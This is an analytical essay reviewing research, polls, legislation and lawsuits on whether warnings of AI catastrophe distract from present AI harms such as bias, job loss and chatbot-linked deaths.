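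The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It claimed that the idea of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) cites their article for the criticism that speculation about future AI draws attention away from proven harms and suits technology companies.

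These critics describe several effects. Warnings of catastrophe might make ordinary people less concerned about present harms, take up space in newspapers and time in parliaments, or help AI companies raise money and avoid regulation. Evidence against one of these effects does not count against the others.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each supposed effect of talk about AI catastrophe occurs, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in AI did surge, for example, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation than warnings of catastrophe. ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rapid development that followed made people more afraid of catastrophe. Even if the warnings did attract some investment, that would not show that anyone gave less attention to bias or fraud.

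The philosopher Huw Price replies that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests that a technology that could threaten the human species should be at least that safe. On this view, anyone who dismisses the warnings needs to be extremely confident that the warnings are wrong.

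One objection is that people could then justify almost any precaution by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. But Price's argument is about which risks deserve attention, so it would hold even if the warnings did distract people. He also thinks the two groups don't need to compete, because regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk and decisions made now will limit what they can do later.

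### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content, not style.

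In the first and third studies, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The table shows how much the headlines about catastrophe raised these ratings. The transfer ratio is the change for present harms divided by the change for catastrophe.

| Study and scale | Catastrophe | Present harms | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.64 |
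| Study 3, from 1 to 5 | +0.25 | +0.12 | 0.48 |
| Study 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | 0.45 |

The rating for present harms rose about half as much as the rating for catastrophe. This ratio should be negative if warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms. But the rise for present harms is less certain. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and if all of them were false, three or four would still look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the rise for present harms was significant only in the first study. On the five-point scale in the third study, the ratio could be from about 0.1 to 0.9, even ignoring uncertainty in the change for catastrophe.

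The rise may not mean that worry spread, either. A headline about machines that threaten humanity portrays AI as powerful, and a reader who believes it might expect AI to be better at everything, harmful or not. If so, the headlines should also have raised ratings of AI's ability to do good. The question was also about what AI could cause, which people can answer without saying how worried they are.

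One result supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Perhaps present harms, such as a biased hiring program, seem less important to someone who has just read about extinction.

But the same people rated present harms as 0.36 points more likely, although this change could more easily be due to chance. If concern depends on both likelihood and impact, the two changes nearly cancel out. For example, if both ratings started at 7, their product would fall only from 49 to 48.4.

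The fall in judged impact did not recur in the third study, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points. That estimate makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, at least among the Americans who took part. Half of the participants in the second study were British, which might explain some of the difference. The impact question also seems to have been a crude measure. Participants gave catastrophic outcomes and present harms about the same impact rating, although one might expect a threat to humanity to score far higher.

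In the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than to cause catastrophe. Hoes concludes in a University of Zurich announcement that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. When the article appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong to believe the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

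In the experiments, people read five headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards. Unlike newspaper editors and legislators, who have limited front-page space and hearing time, they did not have to choose between bias and extinction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, attention to climate change fell sharply while worry about it hardly changed. Warnings of AI catastrophe could likewise displace news coverage of present harms without making anyone less concerned about them.

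### Legislation, funding and conference agendas

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that attention to AI catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but do not show whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

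Lawmaking in 2023 gives some indication of whether warnings of AI catastrophe, which became prominent that spring, diverted legislators from present harms. If they had, laws on those harms should have become rarer or at least stalled. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* that American state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI that year, more than five times as many as in 2022. Fourteen became law, and several of those dealt with present uses of AI, such as profiling, policing and deepfakes in political advertisements.

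Support for government regulation of AI also rose among local officials. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 of them in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support rose in both parties, but much more among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured regulation by 2023. Most officials also favoured specific policies on data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and the safety and fairness of AI systems.

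President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, announced that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside more severe dangers. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which fights bias in AI, had warned that talk of extinction would divert resources, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Her organisation's funding also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted it about $570,000 over five years ($114,000 a year), and in August 2023 it granted $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year).

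The warnings probably didn't cause a collapse in action on present harms, but these facts don't rule out a smaller effect. ChatGPT drew attention to AI in general, so work on bias might have gained even more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Foundations often take months to decide on grants, so money awarded in August may reflect priorities from before the spring.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 looks more like distraction. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, which left one for threats to democracy, human rights and equality. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That may be true, but it helps people facing those harms only if those bodies and governments act.

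### Chatbot deaths and fear of extinction

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi could also show whether reading about present harms makes people more concerned about catastrophe, since one group read only about present harms. Their article charts that group's average ratings but gives numerical estimates only for the headlines about catastrophe. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate this effect. For now, the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

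Concern about present AI harms might spill over into concern about catastrophe, because people who read about one AI's sabotage thought worse of AIs in general. Similarly, a chatbot that harms a child might make parents suspicious of all AI. But someone can think AI companies are careless without believing that their products could one day overpower humanity.

In August 2025, the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, led to a lawsuit and wide news coverage of a chatbot's possible role. Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI suicide" rose suddenly in the month of the lawsuit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, though they had stayed near zero even after the 2023 statement on extinction.

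There was also a small peak in searches for "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues treat it as a by-product of interest in the suicide, but that is what spillover of attention would look like. Some people may have read about the death and then wondered what else AI might do. Alternatively, news articles may have mentioned warnings of extinction, which readers then looked up. Search data cannot distinguish these explanations or show that anyone became more worried.

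Having a single, identifiable victim may not explain the attention that such deaths receive. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which participants found stories about AI harming one identifiable person less vivid than stories about harm to groups. The difference in vividness statistically accounted for the difference in their concern. This is the reverse of the usual "identifiable victim effect", although the write-up describes it as consistent with earlier research on that effect. If the result holds, catastrophe does not attract less concern just because it would affect billions of people rather than one. The difficulty may be that it has never happened, so any story about it has to be invented.

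### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk to the public about present harms instead of extinction. They work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy and campaigns, and they say they want to mobilise people. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least persuasive, judged by whether the messages would lead to action such as signing a petition.

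Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children were also highly effective. Messages about extinction did worst overall but ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible harms motivate people more than abstract ones.

The other three themes fit this conclusion less well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and better than those about inequality or mental health, even though people have to imagine an attack with AI-designed weapons, while many already live with inequality or mental illness. Familiarity may matter as much as concreteness, since everyone has heard of nuclear and biological weapons. The researchers think that world events at the time raised the weapons messages' scores.

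The wording of individual messages also mattered. One message about mental health, in which a speaker says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the average for the whole theme. There were only three messages on extinction, so a better-worded one might have done less badly.

The test shows only which messages people preferred, because they had to choose between them. Messages about jobs could have ranked first even if none of the 18 would have persuaded anyone to sign anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with political action, and many thought retraining was their responsibility. Children may therefore be a better subject for campaigners than the scores suggest, because parents can more easily blame a company for harm to a child.

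People can be concerned about extinction even though it scored low. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. People thus say they are about equally concerned about loss of control, jobs and relationships. These concerns may differ in how easily people can think of something to do about them, or in how often people think of them. When asked about important problems in general, people in the five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

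Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages partly to people's reluctance to think about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a strong version of this explanation, because people who read about catastrophe became more inclined to believe that AI could cause one, although they may still not have wanted to do anything about it.

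### From jobs and children to laws against catastrophe

The proposed strategy also depends on public anger about chatbots and lost jobs leading to laws that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a government responding to suicides linked to chatbots might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, pay for harm they cause and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors who can check a chatbot's effect on teenagers might later check whether a model helps people build weapons.

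Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people act, but not whether those people would also support limits on the most powerful models. They compare this step with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a lasting political agenda called "the environment", but say the comparison is not a prediction. They also accept that campaigns could end with age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans that reassure the public and do little else.

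A campaign that produces only a narrow AI law could leave less public pressure for measures against catastrophe than there was before. This is plausible because concern about both the environment and the climate fell after Germany decided to close its reactors. Parents who see a government ban companion chatbots for children may similarly conclude that someone is dealing with AI.

A simple experiment could test whether concern about a present AI harm spreads to concern about catastrophe. Some participants would read about a child harmed by a chatbot, and others about a child harmed by a faulty toy. Everyone would then say how worried they were about losing control of AI, and whether they supported age limits, tests before release and a cap on the power of new models. If the chatbot story raised support only for age limits, a strategy of using present harms to win broader rules would need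 more than public concern to work. A third group could read the chatbot story and then learn that the government had already introduced age limits. If this group supported the other measures less than the group that read only the story, that would suggest that a narrow law reduces pressure for broader ones.

The survey also suggests a common cause for some of these worries. Trippenbach and colleagues describe AI as part of a "grievance complex" of social and economic changes that make life feel less secure. Women and people with lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. Overall, 42% of people thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Such distrust could raise worries about jobs, children and loss of control together.

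### An audience at Harvard

Direct arguments about extinction can change some people's minds. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the discussion and raised counterarguments. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), the two surveyed the audience before and after the event.

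Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third gave a higher answer the second time, 7% gave a lower one, and the rest did not change their answer. The table shows how the change varied with how much respondents already knew about the argument.

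| Earlier familiarity | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a national poll in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The event is therefore weak evidence of how a less interested audience would react.

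The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt they should give a higher answer after listening to the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. They may include people the talk annoyed, so the small number of lower estimates is weak evidence that the talk caused no backlash. The apparent reversal among experts is based on two people.

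Even so, most of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates after about an hour, without anyone first making them worry about jobs or children. This is evidence against the view that people instinctively reject warnings of extinction. It is weaker evidence against the view that such warnings don't mobilise people, because the audience only had to answer questions. The survey also had no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether concern about them rose or fell.

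### American opinion in 2026

Americans became more worried about AI and some of its concrete effects in 2026. In September, KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reported that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year. More American workers feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete.

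These trends could mean that worries about specific harms are spreading to AI as a whole, but better models, job cuts and news coverage could also have raised each worry separately. General questions about AI make it harder to tell, because someone who says that AI worries them may be thinking of their electricity bill, their child's homework or human extinction.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are a useful case because people can oppose one without fearing AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll from October. According to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% of Americans in the poll said AI was bad for society, and about two-thirds opposed new data centres. So at least nearly a tenth of Americans opposed data centres without saying that AI was bad for society. Even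 more people opposed data centres in their own communities. Worry about AI catastrophe does not explain this extra opposition, because a dangerous AI would be just as dangerous if it ran in another state. Noise, land use and the cost of electricity are more likely reasons.

Party differences also suggest that the two worries are partly separate. According to the title of the PBS News report, concern about AI's environmental effects crosses party lines. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. If people's view of AI's risks depended mainly on its environmental effects, the gap between the parties should have been smaller. Spillover is still possible, because it could have raised concern equally in both parties without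 changing the gap.

A panel study would be more informative than any of these polls. Researchers could survey the same people before and after a company announces a data centre nearby, along with people in similar places without one, and ask how worried they are about losing control of AI.

### Coalitions and lawsuits

Campaigners can link present AI harms to AI catastrophe themselves, without waiting for concern to spread from one to the other. On 12 November 2026 the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices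 and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The suit is a legal form of issue linkage. Consumer law usually deals with harm to buyers, such as false advertising, but campaigners are using it here against a danger to everyone. The plaintiffs also present warnings of catastrophe as a reason to stop technology companies. *Nature*'s editors did not foresee this use, because they thought that talk of an all-powerful machine helped those companies avoid regulation.

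Narayanan argues that since Biden's executive order, people concerned about present AI harms and people concerned about AI catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate. A requirement to report what a model can do, for instance, helps both those looking for bias and those looking for dangerous abilities. The two groups may still compete for resources, such as inspectors' time.

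Such coalitions can also attract opponents. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns about present harms could lead the industry and its allies to organise against them and dismiss the risks as a moral panic. They mention several new American political action committees that aim to elect legislators who oppose regulating AI. It would be backlash if voters who had supported safety rules turned against them because they felt that campaigners had used a child's death to promote an unrelated cause. The committees are not clearly backlash, since investors who never wanted regulation have not changed their minds.

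Some people who fear AI catastrophe believe that linking it with present harms has already hurt their cause. They say many politicians in Washington came to associate the word "safety" with efforts to control bias in AI, and stopped listening to warnings about losing control of AI. If so, concern about present harms weakened action against catastrophe, which is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. This is plausible, because climate policies lost support when combined with social justice measures, but the people who make this complaint have not measured how much support they lost through the association.

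Researchers could study whether adding measures against present harms changes support for a law on testing advanced AI models. Some participants would read about the law alone, while others would read about it combined with checks for racial bias, protection for children or help for workers who lose their jobs. Researchers would need to report the results separately for Democrats and Republicans, because an addition that attracts Democrats could drive away as many Republicans and leave average support unchanged.
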